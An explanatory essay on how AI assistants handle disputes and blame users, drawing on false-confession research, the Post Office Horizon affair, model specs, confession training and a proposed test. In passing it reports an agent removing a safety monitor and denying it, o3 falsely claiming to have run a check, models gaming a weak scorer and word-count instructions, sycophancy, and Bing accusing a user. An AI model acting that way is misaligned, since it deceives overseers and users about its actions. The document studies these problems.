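Psychologists who study real cases have described how a person comes to believe a false charge. *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* sets out five stages. First, something makes the suspect distrust their memory. Second, they find it plausible that the event happened, and third, they accept that it may have. Fourth, they try to reconstruct it, often with help from the police. Finally, the confusion clears and they usually withdraw the confession. The second stage is harder to reach when the alleged act is more serious. Mistyping a date is easy to believe, so a user accused of it could reach that stage quickly.

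### Which way would an assistant's blame push people?

The experiments show that disagreement from an AI lowers people's confidence and that a false accusation from a person can make people confess to a mistake they didn't make. An assistant's blame may have the same effects, but this is an inference. It is plausible because people gave in to a chatbot's arguments more readily than to another participant's. However, the accusation by Sam, an on-screen character, had no detectable effect on whom players held responsible.

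Blame could also make people less likely to switch to the AI's answer. In the robot experiments, people trusted a machine less after it had blamed them. The doctors who trusted the AI least were the most likely to reject its correct diagnoses. A user who takes offence might keep an answer they would otherwise have dropped, whether it was right or wrong. The invented example assumed that self-doubt would outweigh this loss of trust. If the loss of trust were stronger, relative AI reliance would fall and relative self-reliance would rise.

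Whether users keep a correct answer probably depends on what they can check. The students at the keyboard had only their memory to weigh against someone who claimed to have seen what they did. A user can scroll up to see what they typed, but if an assistant accuses them of misremembering a contract they no longer have, they are in much the same position.

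## Are errors still found and fixed when users are blamed?

Blame can also affect whether anyone corrects the assistant's mistakes, since the user is often the only person who sees them. For an error to be fixed in a conversation, the user must notice it and object, and the assistant must accept the objection.

In an invented example, users notice 60% of an assistant's errors, object to 70% of those they notice and persuade the assistant 80% of the time when they object. They then get about 34% of the errors fixed (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8). If blame discourages users from objecting and the assistant resists the objections they do make, they might object to only 40% of the errors they notice and persuade the assistant only 50% of the time. They would then get 12% of the errors fixed (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5).

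| Out of 1,000 errors (invented figures) | Without blame | With blame |
|---|---|---|
| Users notice | 600 | 600 |
| Users object to | 420 | 240 |
| The assistant corrects | 336 | 120 |

Because the rates of objection and acceptance multiply, a moderate decline in each produces a large decline in the share of errors fixed. If only the objections fell, 19% of the errors would still be fixed, and if only the assistant's acceptance fell, 21% would be.

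An assistant usually blames a user after the user has objected, so any fall in objections would come mainly from people who had been blamed before or who gave up after the first reply. No published experiment appears to have tested whether objections do fall. Users might stop objecting because they feel ashamed, as some of Sam's players did, or because disagreement from an AI makes people less sure even of correct answers. They might also get annoyed and argue harder.

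The evidence is better for the last step, in which the assistant accepts or rejects the correction. Small models trained against sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of valid corrections, so assuming a 50% acceptance rate is not unusually pessimistic for such models.

### Errors that developers never hear about

Correcting an error in one conversation doesn't fix it for other users. The developer has to know about the error to do that, and can learn about it from users. Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs after a user reported that a transcript contained messages they had never sent. If the user had believed the messages were theirs, they would have had no reason to report them.

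Suppose 10,000 people encounter the same error, 6,000 notice that something is wrong, and one in 100 of those reports it. The developer receives 60 reports. If blame convinces half of the 6,000 that the mistake was their own, the developer receives 30. That would still be enough to reveal a common bug, but the missing reports would come disproportionately from people who can't check, because blame is most likely to convince them. Developers would still receive reports of assistants miscounting the e's in "seventeen", which anyone can count, but far fewer of assistants wrongly accusing users of misremembering a document they no longer have.

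Developers can also test their models and, where privacy rules allow it, read conversations. But a conversation that ends with the user writing "sorry, my mistake" looks like user error, even if the assistant was wrong. A developer who counted it as a success would be measuring how well the assistant persuaded the user.

People sometimes hold themselves responsible for a chatbot's behaviour even when nobody accuses them. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people aged 19 to 29 about manipulative design in language models. Each participant read 11 short scenarios with two possible chatbot replies, one neutral and one that used a tactic such as flattery, unrequested product recommendations or a false claim to professional credentials. The interviewer asked whether either reply felt manipulative, and later who was responsible.

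When participants noticed a tactic and considered it deceptive, many held the company's design choices responsible. When they missed it or thought it normal, they more often held the model or the user responsible. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 29 participants noticed the manipulation. In that scenario, 22 participants held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user. When a chatbot flattered someone about their intelligence, only 17 noticed, and six participants held the user responsible. One of those six reasoned that users "just blindly trust" the model.

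This evidence is modest, partly because none of the scenarios involved a chatbot that blamed its user. The two scenarios compared here also differ in more than how easy the tactic was to notice, since people may expect anyone to see through a compliment but not to check a counsellor's licence. The paper's totals conflict too, with participants noticing the manipulation in 83% of cases by one count but in about 7.5 of the 11 scenarios (68%) by another. The higher count may include people who recognised a tactic only after the interviewer explained it.

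The interviews show how an error can go unreported. Some participants who sensed something odd doubted their own judgement or assumed that language models work that way. One, who rated her knowledge of AI at one out of five, said of the flattering reply, "I would immediately assume that the AI is right." If an assistant told her she had misread something, she would probably not argue much.

### The Post Office Horizon affair

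The best documented case of an organisation blaming users for a system's faults comes from the British Post Office. The system, Horizon, was ordinary accounting software with no language model, and it did not argue with users. The accusations came from people, who had powers over the users that no chatbot has.

The Post Office began installing Horizon, software supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in about September 1999. Postmasters, who ran many of those branches under contract, had to use it for their accounts. The public Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs sometimes made the software show losses or gains that had never happened. Some Fujitsu employees had discovered this before the rollout. The inquiry also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could make such errors.

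Whenever the Post Office held postmasters liable for a shortfall, it said that the loss was real and that Horizon's data was "wholly reliable". Postmasters later sued, alleging that the helpline had also misinformed them about problems with the software. According to Computer Weekly, evidence at the trial showed that the Post Office had known about problems and not told the postmasters.

Postmasters completed the first two steps of a correction. They noticed that their accounts didn't balance, and they began to complain almost as soon as the Horizon software arrived. Members of Parliament took up their complaints, but the Post Office kept denying that the software produced false data, so the correction failed at the third step.

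Objecting could also be risky. The Post Office ended the contract of one postmaster, Alan Bates, while he was openly challenging Horizon's accuracy. Bates believes his challenge was the reason, according to a High Court judgment quoted in a document published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025).

Between 2000 and 2013, the Post Office itself prosecuted postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales, using Horizon's figures as evidence that money was missing. Public prosecutors brought similar cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence, and that another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted. The Post Office suspended thousands more. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation by mid-2025. Families attribute 13 suicides to the false shortfalls. The inquiry could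 not establish this link in every case but considers it a real possibility.

Many of the accused accepted some blame. The inquiry has little doubt that lawyers advised many of them to plead guilty to false accounting, because a conviction for theft would probably have meant immediate prison. Postmasters who got their jobs back after a suspension had usually accepted liability for the shortfall. Like the students who signed a confession about the ALT key, they had reasons to accept blame whether or not they had done anything wrong.

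The postmasters' admissions and convictions then made Horizon look more reliable. The Court of Appeal's *Approved Judgement between Roger Allen and Others and Post Office Limited* quotes a court's 2021 finding that each successful prosecution had seemed to reinforce Horizon's reliability. The Post Office made the mistake in Elga's horse-race argument. It assumed that Horizon was right and counted every disagreement as a postmaster's error or crime. It could then point to a long list of dishonest postmasters, but the list depended on that assumption.

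Some shortfalls did result from mistakes by postmasters or their staff, so the Post Office would have been wrong to blame the software every time. It needed to investigate each case and compare branches to find the cause. Kelley's consensus cue would have been especially useful, because the same unexplained loss in many branches suggests a fault in their shared software. The Post Office received the complaints from all branches, while each postmaster saw only their own, and the postmasters did not form an alliance until 2009. Similarly, each user of an assistant sees only their own conversations, and only the developer can tell whether thousands of people have had the same dispute.

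The affair also shows that an organisation can receive plenty of reports and still fail to act on them if it treats each complaint as evidence against the person who made it. Fujitsu employees knew about the bugs, and the Post Office had received complaints for years.

About 555 claimants took the Post Office to court, and in 2019 the High Court accepted their main arguments in two judgments. Then 42 former postmasters challenged their convictions in the Court of Appeal in *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021). According to a later judgment (Court of Appeal, 2021), the court quashed the convictions of 39 and dismissed the other three appeals. The Post Office (2025) has since apologised and acknowledged that it "did not listen to postmasters".

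### The presumption that the computer was right

The law made it harder for postmasters to defend themselves. According to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a 1984 act allowed courts in England and Wales to accept a computer-produced document as evidence only if someone showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. There also had to be no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use had made the document inaccurate.

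The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended scrapping this rule in 1997. Since 2000, when the Post Office was still installing Horizon, courts have instead presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the defence shows that the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on the evidence must prove that the software worked.

A defendant can therefore rebut the presumption in principle, but the organisation that runs the software usually holds the evidence needed, such as error logs and records of known bugs. The Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had denied defendants disclosure of any material that could undermine its case, and had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating a shortfall on the screen as a certain loss and leaving the accused to prove otherwise. The presumption made hiding evidence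 more effective, because defendants needed that evidence to rebut it.

The UK government asked for views on reform between January and April 2025. It proposed that any change should cover evidence generated by software, including AI, and exclude material that a device merely records, such as photographs or text messages between people. It also warned in a press release that requiring prosecutors to prove that any computer device works correctly could affect how quickly courts complete cases. In September 2026 it had announced no decision and was still promising to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

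An assistant's chat log would be hard to classify under the proposed line. It contains both what the user typed and what the model generated, and in the Cursor case the software had labelled some of the model's text as the user's. If a court presumed the log was correct, the user would have to prove that they had never sent that text.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry isn't finished either. Its first volume, published in July 2025, covers the harm to postmasters and their compensation. It states what employees knew but leaves the supporting evidence to later volumes. In mid-November 2026 the inquiry had yet to publish those volumes and was giving the people it criticises a chance to respond. The police are waiting for the final report before they recommend any charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

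### When the user is wrong and needs to know

An assistant that never told users they were wrong would avoid false accusations, but it would leave users' errors in place. To fix such an error, the assistant has to recognise it and point it out, and the user has to understand that it has done so. *Pushback in a Haystack* tests how well the last two steps work.

The researchers turned exam questions into false statements, such as the claim that sunspots increase every hundred years, and put them to GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and five open models in five languages. Some prompts asked whether the statement was true. In others, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms on the subject, or a professor asked for academic papers, and mentioned the false statement in passing.

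Most models objected less often when the user wanted search terms or papers than when they asked directly whether the statement was true. The models therefore failed to mention errors they could identify when asked. Across these requests for help, 65.3% of replies contained some pushback. Models were also less likely to object when the student attributed the claim to a textbook rather than a friend.

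The researchers then labelled the phrases in each reply. They used "explicit refutation" for phrases saying that a claim is false or needs correcting, and "indirect pushback" for hedged phrases, such as calling the claim "possibly an oversimplification". They counted praise and confirmation as affirmation. Pushback was mixed with affirmation in 29.4% of replies to requests for help, and in 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The affirmation usually came first. Replies averaged 46.7 lines, of which only two or three contained pushback.

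To find out what readers took from such replies, the researchers recruited 300 people online: 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese. They told participants that the task was to pick out good search terms, and randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of reply: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone. Each participant read five real model replies to false statements and rated each statement's accuracy before and after reading the reply.

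Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved beliefs towards the truth. But even then, fewer than half of the final ratings called the false statement inaccurate:

| Kind of reply | English speakers | German speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | 46.7% | 43.8% |
| Indirect pushback | 28.7% | 28.6% |

Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only replies that affirmed first and then pushed back indirectly changed beliefs significantly. Chinese speakers may read polite disagreement differently, but the experiment can't establish that. They were also more educated on average and read partly different statements, and each kind of reply had only about 25 readers per language.

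The explicit replies contained several phrases of refutation, while the indirect ones had at most two lines of pushback, so some of the difference in results may come from how much pushback people read rather than how direct it was. The participants were also looking for search terms, and may have paid less attention to whether the statement was true than a student with an exam the next day would.

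To reduce missed errors, the researchers started the model's reply with "Wait a minute" and let it continue. Models then objected to false statements more often, and in English some objected as often as they did when asked directly. But some models also began to object to more true statements.

The four kinds of reply were not designed to test blame, but their examples show that blame and directness are separate. Examples of explicit refutation include "that is false", which is about the claim and blames nobody. Examples of indirect pushback include "your confusion", which blames the user without stating what is wrong, and so has the disadvantages of both blame and vagueness.

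An assistant can correct users clearly without blaming them. It can tell a student, "That's incorrect. Sunspot numbers peak about every 11 years, not every hundred." This correction doesn't blame the student, so softening it to "that may be a slight oversimplification" wouldn't reduce blame, and the student might still believe the wrong figure when they take an exam.

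## What should an assistant do when a user says it is wrong?

Even when an assistant corrects a user clearly, the user may reply that the assistant is wrong. The assistant then has to take the objection seriously without knowing whether it is justified. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document on how their models should behave, and parts of both apply to disputes.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

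OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which a newer version has since replaced, had detailed rules on disagreement. Under these rules, a model should not change its stance "solely to agree with the user", and the facts in its answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question. It must not tell white lies to make someone feel better. If it makes a significant error, it should admit this at once, then correct course or ask for guidance.

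The same version ranked answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. Bing's insistence that the year was 2022 falls in the last category. The ranking also counts against a model that hedges everything, because a hedged right answer ranks below a confident right one.

One example in the 2025 Spec is close to a dispute. A user says the Earth is flat, and the model answers that scientists agree it is roughly a sphere. If the user simply insists, the model keeps its answer but stops arguing. OpenAI's approved reply is "Scientific consensus says otherwise, but I'm not here to persuade you!"

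On 29 October 2026 OpenAI announced a reorganised Model Spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version rests on five values, which ask a model to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and transparent, respect people's agency and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means that the model is truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. The model should still approach questions objectively by default. Users can ask it to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't adopt one on a guess that they would like to hear it.

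The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also covers how models use memories and earlier conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and shouldn't claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows it did. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't deny that an earlier message exists when it can't look it up.

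Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why Anthropic wants certain behaviour so that they can apply broad principles in new situations. Anthropic keeps a few absolute rules for especially high-stakes behaviour, but warns that models can apply rules badly in unforeseen situations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and finds OpenAI's new Model Spec similar in substance to the old one.

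Neither approach explains how a model should decide whether it or the user has the better evidence, which is the central problem in a dispute. A model that wrongly treats 2024 as the current year can refuse to change its answer and still follow the rule against agreeing just to please. An honest character doesn't prevent this error either, because a model with old training data will sincerely give the wrong year.

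OpenAI's examples from 2025 mostly avoid the hard case, in which the user is right and the model doesn't detect its own mistake. In the flat-Earth example, the model is right. In the two examples of correcting an error, about the capital of Australia and a pair of equations, the model detects the mistake without a user's help.

The 2025 Spec also let a developer override the honesty rule with an explicit instruction. In one example, a company tells its chatbot, Fred, to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and the approved reply to a user who asks is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." OpenAI added that using a model to mislead people may break its usage policies. Still, a user in a dispute with a company's chatbot can't be sure whether it is following OpenAI's rules or the company's.

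Models also don't always follow the published rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. In tests described on OpenAI's alignment blog, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall for compliance on text-only prompts. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, the week before the new version came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

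### A procedure for disputes

The steps below apply the earlier findings on probability, blame and trust, but nobody has tested these steps together. They have to work when the assistant doesn't know who is right, so they can't begin with "if the user is mistaken".

1. Restate the claim in dispute. "You see a termination clause on page nine, and the text I received ends at page eight" leaves open that both parties are right about different files. It also keeps the argument from drifting, as Bing's did, from a film to a phone to the user's manners.

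2. Ask who is better placed to know about this kind of question. The assistant should settle this before it goes back over its reasons, or its own answer will start to look like evidence of the user's confusion.

3. Check again in a way that could give a different result. The assistant can search, run a program, open the log or count letters one by one. Recalling the same fact a second time doesn't count. If it has no means of checking, it should tell the user.

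4. Give the evidence and a level of confidence. OpenAI's 2025 rules preferred phrases such as "I think" to percentages unless someone asks for numbers. Since models report their confidence unreliably, it often helps more to give the source: "I looked this up just now" or "I'm going by training data that may be a year old." The 2025 Spec generally allowed a model to tell users its knowledge cutoff and which tools it has.

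5. Admit any part in the error, specifically. "I told you 2023 and then 2022" is something both parties can verify. If the assistant doesn't know why it made the mistake, "I don't know why" is a complete answer, and a more honest one than an invented clipboard fault.

6. Name a user's error only with evidence, and as a fact about the claim. The evidence must not depend on the assistant's own answer being right. "The header of this file reads 'draft 2'" meets that condition, while "you weren't paying attention" is a guess about the person. In one of OpenAI's examples a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle, and the approved reply is that the model can't quite make out the label, followed by a request for the name. The user learns what is wrong with the photo and hears nothing about their photography.

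7. Offer a test that the user can run. The best ones are quick and could prove the assistant wrong: "If your copy has nine pages, I'm missing one."

8. Yield to evidence and not to insistence. A source, a clock reading or a flaw in the assistant's reasoning is a reason to reconsider. So is a first objection from someone who is well placed to know. A fifth repetition of it is not.

The assistant can do most of this silently. When a user corrects the spelling of their own name, they need only a brief apology and the right spelling.

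Sometimes an assistant can't check a user's evidence, but the evidence isn't obviously bad. An example is a pasted news article when the assistant can't search. The assistant can then answer conditionally: "I can't confirm this report, but if it is accurate, here is what follows." With an answer like this, ChatGPT would not have had to choose between calling a BBC report a forgery and accepting it on trust.

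Accepting a claim is also different from acting on it. An assistant can take a user's word for the date at almost no risk, but a user who insists that "you already agreed to refund me" is asking for money. KIberblick describes an example in the new Spec of an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. Likewise, in a dispute, the more harm an action would do if the user were wrong, the more the assistant should check before acting, whoever seems to be right.

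### The Bing dispute, with the user right

This procedure would have ended the February 2023 argument almost at once. When the user objected, Bing needed only to compare two dates it had given: 16 December 2022 for the release of *Avatar: The Way of Water*, and 12 February 2023 for the current date. It could then have replied, "You're right. The film opened in December, so it's already showing. I was wrong to say it wasn't out."

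Suppose Bing still made its next mistake and switched to 2022, and the user then said their phone showed 2023. Bing can't see the phone, but it is part of a search engine, so the natural response is to search and then say, "I don't have a clock to check, so I searched, and today's news pages are dated February 2023, as your phone shows. I gave you the right year at first and then changed it, which was my mistake." If search wasn't working, Bing could still say that the phone was better evidence than its memory and continue with 2023.

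When the user next suggests that Bing got it wrong because it is new, Bing can't determine whether that is the cause, so it can reply, "That may be so, but I can't tell what caused it."

When the user offered reasons for 2022 after arguing for 2023, Bing had good evidence of a slip and could have dealt with it by asking, "You wrote 2022. Did you mean 2023?" This would have pointed out the user's error and quoted the evidence for it, without addressing who was right about the year.

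The rewritten version leaves out the accusation of bad intentions, which had no basis in anything the user had typed. It also leaves out the demand for an apology, which wouldn't have helped the user find a cinema.

### The same dispute, with the user wrong

Now suppose the user's phone has reset to February 2022. The user asks when the film opens, and the assistant answers that it opened in December 2022 and is showing now. The user objects that December 2022 is ten months away.

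The assistant can't yet tell this case from the last one, so it starts the same way: "We disagree about the year. The date I've been given is 12 February 2023. Let me check it." After searching, it says, "Several cinemas list showings tonight, 12 February 2023, so I'm confident the film is out."

The user replies that their phone says 2022. If the phone and the date supplied to the assistant are equally reliable, neither is more likely to be right. But the listings come from neither source, so their 2023 dates are evidence that the phone is wrong. The assistant can reply, "I believe you about what the phone shows. But the listings and today's news are all dated 2023, so the phone's date is probably wrong. You can check it against another device or any news site."

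Bing also told its user that the phone was wrong. The claim is acceptable here because the assistant has evidence for it, and it still says "probably" because it hasn't seen the phone. It suggests a reset clock, which the user can find and fix, rather than guessing at a virus.

If the user answers only "No, it's 2022, you're wrong", the assistant has no new evidence to consider. It can reply, "I still think it's 2023, for the reasons I gave. If a second device also shows 2022, I'll look again." It should then stop arguing, though it can still offer the showtimes in case they are useful.

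### Objections to the procedure

This could encourage sycophancy, because a model that learns to reconsider whenever someone objects may also learn to give in. The last step is meant to prevent this, but it depends on the third, and some subjects offer nothing to look up. Willison quotes an Anthropic study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, which found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. A search can't establish whether someone's partner is selfish. The procedure therefore protects a correct answer best when the answer can be checked. Otherwise, the assistant has to rely on the simpler rule that repeating a claim adds no evidence, and on checking whether it can name anything new that changed its mind.

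Another objection is that users will repeat a mistake if the assistant doesn't tell them why they made it. The procedure allows the assistant to name a cause when it has evidence. If the evidence points to the user, the assistant should be direct, since readers often miss a hedged correction. For example, if three uploads in a row have "draft" in the header, it should point out the pattern. When it can't tell which cause is right, confidently naming the wrong one would teach the user something false, so it can instead list the likely causes and a way to tell them apart: "Either this is an earlier draft or the upload lost a page. The page count in your copy will tell you which."

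The third objection is that assistants could simply apologise for everything, since people in the robot experiments liked a machine that took the blame and didn't detectably mind when the blame was undeserved. But OpenAI has seen what can happen when user approval outweighs other evidence. Willison (2025) quotes its account of a sycophantic update to ChatGPT. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and most automated tests looked good, but some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update, then had to roll it back.

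A false apology sends the user to fix the wrong thing, and it misleads any developer who reads the conversation into recording an error the assistant never made. An assistant can show sympathy without accepting fault, for example by saying, "That's a frustrating thing to find an hour before the deadline."

The last objection concerns danger. If a user insists that a carbon monoxide alarm is faulty and wants to go back to bed, "I'm not here to persuade you" is a terrible reply. The assistant should be firm because the stakes are high. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the alarm is faulty. If going outside for nothing does 1 unit of harm and staying with a real leak does 1,000, the expected harm is 100 from staying and at most 1 from leaving. So the assistant can agree that the user is probably right about the alarm and still tell them to get out now and call the emergency services.

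Even then, blaming the user adds nothing. In an example from the 2025 Spec, a user asks whether it's bad to take fentanyl twice a week. OpenAI approved a reply that describes the risk of overdose and addiction and suggests where to find help. It rejected one that also warns of the danger but opens with disapproval, refusing "in good conscience" to endorse the habit.

### Training a model to confess

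A model can follow this procedure only if it will report its own mistakes. In December 2025, OpenAI described confessions, a training method meant to make models do this.

After the model answers a user, the software asks it for a confession report. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or borderline cases. During training, a separate scoring model rewards the report only for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it took shortcuts.

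OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. In one, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the count was right. It wrote in its confession that it had missed the target.

Across the tests, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If the model had misbehaved in half of all cases, it would have hidden or missed about 9% of its misbehaviour.

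Another experiment used a weak scoring model that was easy to fool. During training, the model being tested learned to exploit the scorer in its main answers, which became less accurate. Its confessions became more accurate, even though the same scorer judged them. According to OpenAI, this is because a truthful account with evidence is usually easier to produce than an invented one that fools the scorer.

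Nearly all the missed confessions came from cases where the model was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't detected its own mistake. Disputes about dates are of the second kind. In April 2025, for example, Gemini would have had nothing to confess, because its training data indicated that the year was 2024. Confessions should work better against false claims about the model's own actions, such as o3's claim to have checked a prime number with a program.

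A model can also confess to an error it didn't make. OpenAI describes most wrong confessions as benign and the result of honest confusion. They would matter more in a dispute, where the user might act on them, and they would make up a larger share of confessions if errors were rare. A hypothetical model might confess to 90% of its faulty answers and wrongly confess to 10% of its sound ones. If half its answers are faulty, as they might be in a test built to provoke faults, 90% of its confessions are true. That share falls to 32% if 5% of its answers are faulty.

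The confession is also separate from the answer the user sees, and OpenAI presents it mainly as a monitoring tool. A product could request a confession whenever a user objects and show the user the relevant part. The product would then need to check the confession as well as the original answer, since either could be wrong.

### Does trained honesty carry over to disputes?

OpenAI's tests didn't include arguments with users. A model that confesses in the tests might also concede a point to an annoyed user, depending on how well this kind of training generalises.

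The most encouraging evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), in which Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is very different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training a model directly on cases like the test improved its score but not its behaviour in separate audits.

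Jack Lindsey was more pessimistic in December 2026, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These two findings are compatible. Some training transfers well, but developers can't assume that theirs will. A model trained on a thousand arguments about what year it is might accept correction about dates but still tell programmers that they ordered a deletion. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that explaining why a user's objection counts as evidence may work better than drilling the model on examples, but their experiments didn't include disputes.

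### A test for disputes

To find out, researchers could build disputes in which they know both who is right and what caused the error. Half the users should be right. Each dispute then ends in one of four ways:

| | Assistant keeps its answer | Assistant changes to the user's answer |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | Wrong persistence | Valid correction |
| User is wrong | Justified persistence | Sycophancy |

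A simple score is the average of how often the assistant yields to users who are right and how often it holds its position against users who are wrong. An assistant that always yields scores 50%, as does one that never yields. Suppose one model holds its position against 95% of wrong users but yields to only 40% of right ones, while another holds its position against 80% and yields to 85%. The first would do better on a test of sycophancy alone, but the second has the higher combined score, 82.5% to 67.5%.

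The disputes should come in matched pairs that look the same to the assistant until it checks. In one pair, the assistant receives eight pages of a contract, and the user objects that the clause is on page nine. In the first version, the user uploaded an eight-page draft. In the second, the user uploaded the right file, but the converter dropped the last page. The assistant can tell them apart by using a tool that reports the uploaded file's original page count. If it says "you sent the wrong draft" without using the tool, it will be wrong in half of these cases and right only by luck in the other half.

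Fault attributions need a separate score. For each one, graders would record whom the assistant held responsible, whether the assistant was right, whether it had evidence, and whether it also criticised the person. Suppose that in 200 disputes the record shows a user's slip in 50, and the assistant attributes the error to the user 40 times. If 24 of those attributions are true and supported, 6 are true but unsupported, and 10 are false, then 60% of its attributions were justified, and it correctly identified 48% of the slips with evidence. Both figures are needed because an assistant that never named a cause would accuse nobody falsely but would leave all 50 users uninformed. The test should include some disputes with no discoverable cause, where "I don't know" is the right answer.

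Researchers could then vary one feature at a time. The user might offer no evidence, a screenshot or a link the assistant can open, and might object once or five times in the same words. The disagreements should cover dates, documents, arithmetic and the assistant's own actions. To measure generalisation, developers would train the assistant on some of these subjects and test it on the others.

A test needs many disputes to detect rare false accusations. If an assistant makes none in *n* disputes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. A test of 300 disputes with no false accusations would rule out only rates above roughly 1%, and at that rate a product with a million disputes a day could make 10,000 false accusations daily.

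Simulated users would be enough for all of this, but they can't show how a reply affects a person. To learn that, researchers would need to put people into the same disputes and randomly assign each person a plain contradiction, a supported fault attribution, blame, or the full procedure. They could then count how many people who were right kept their answer and how many who were wrong changed it.
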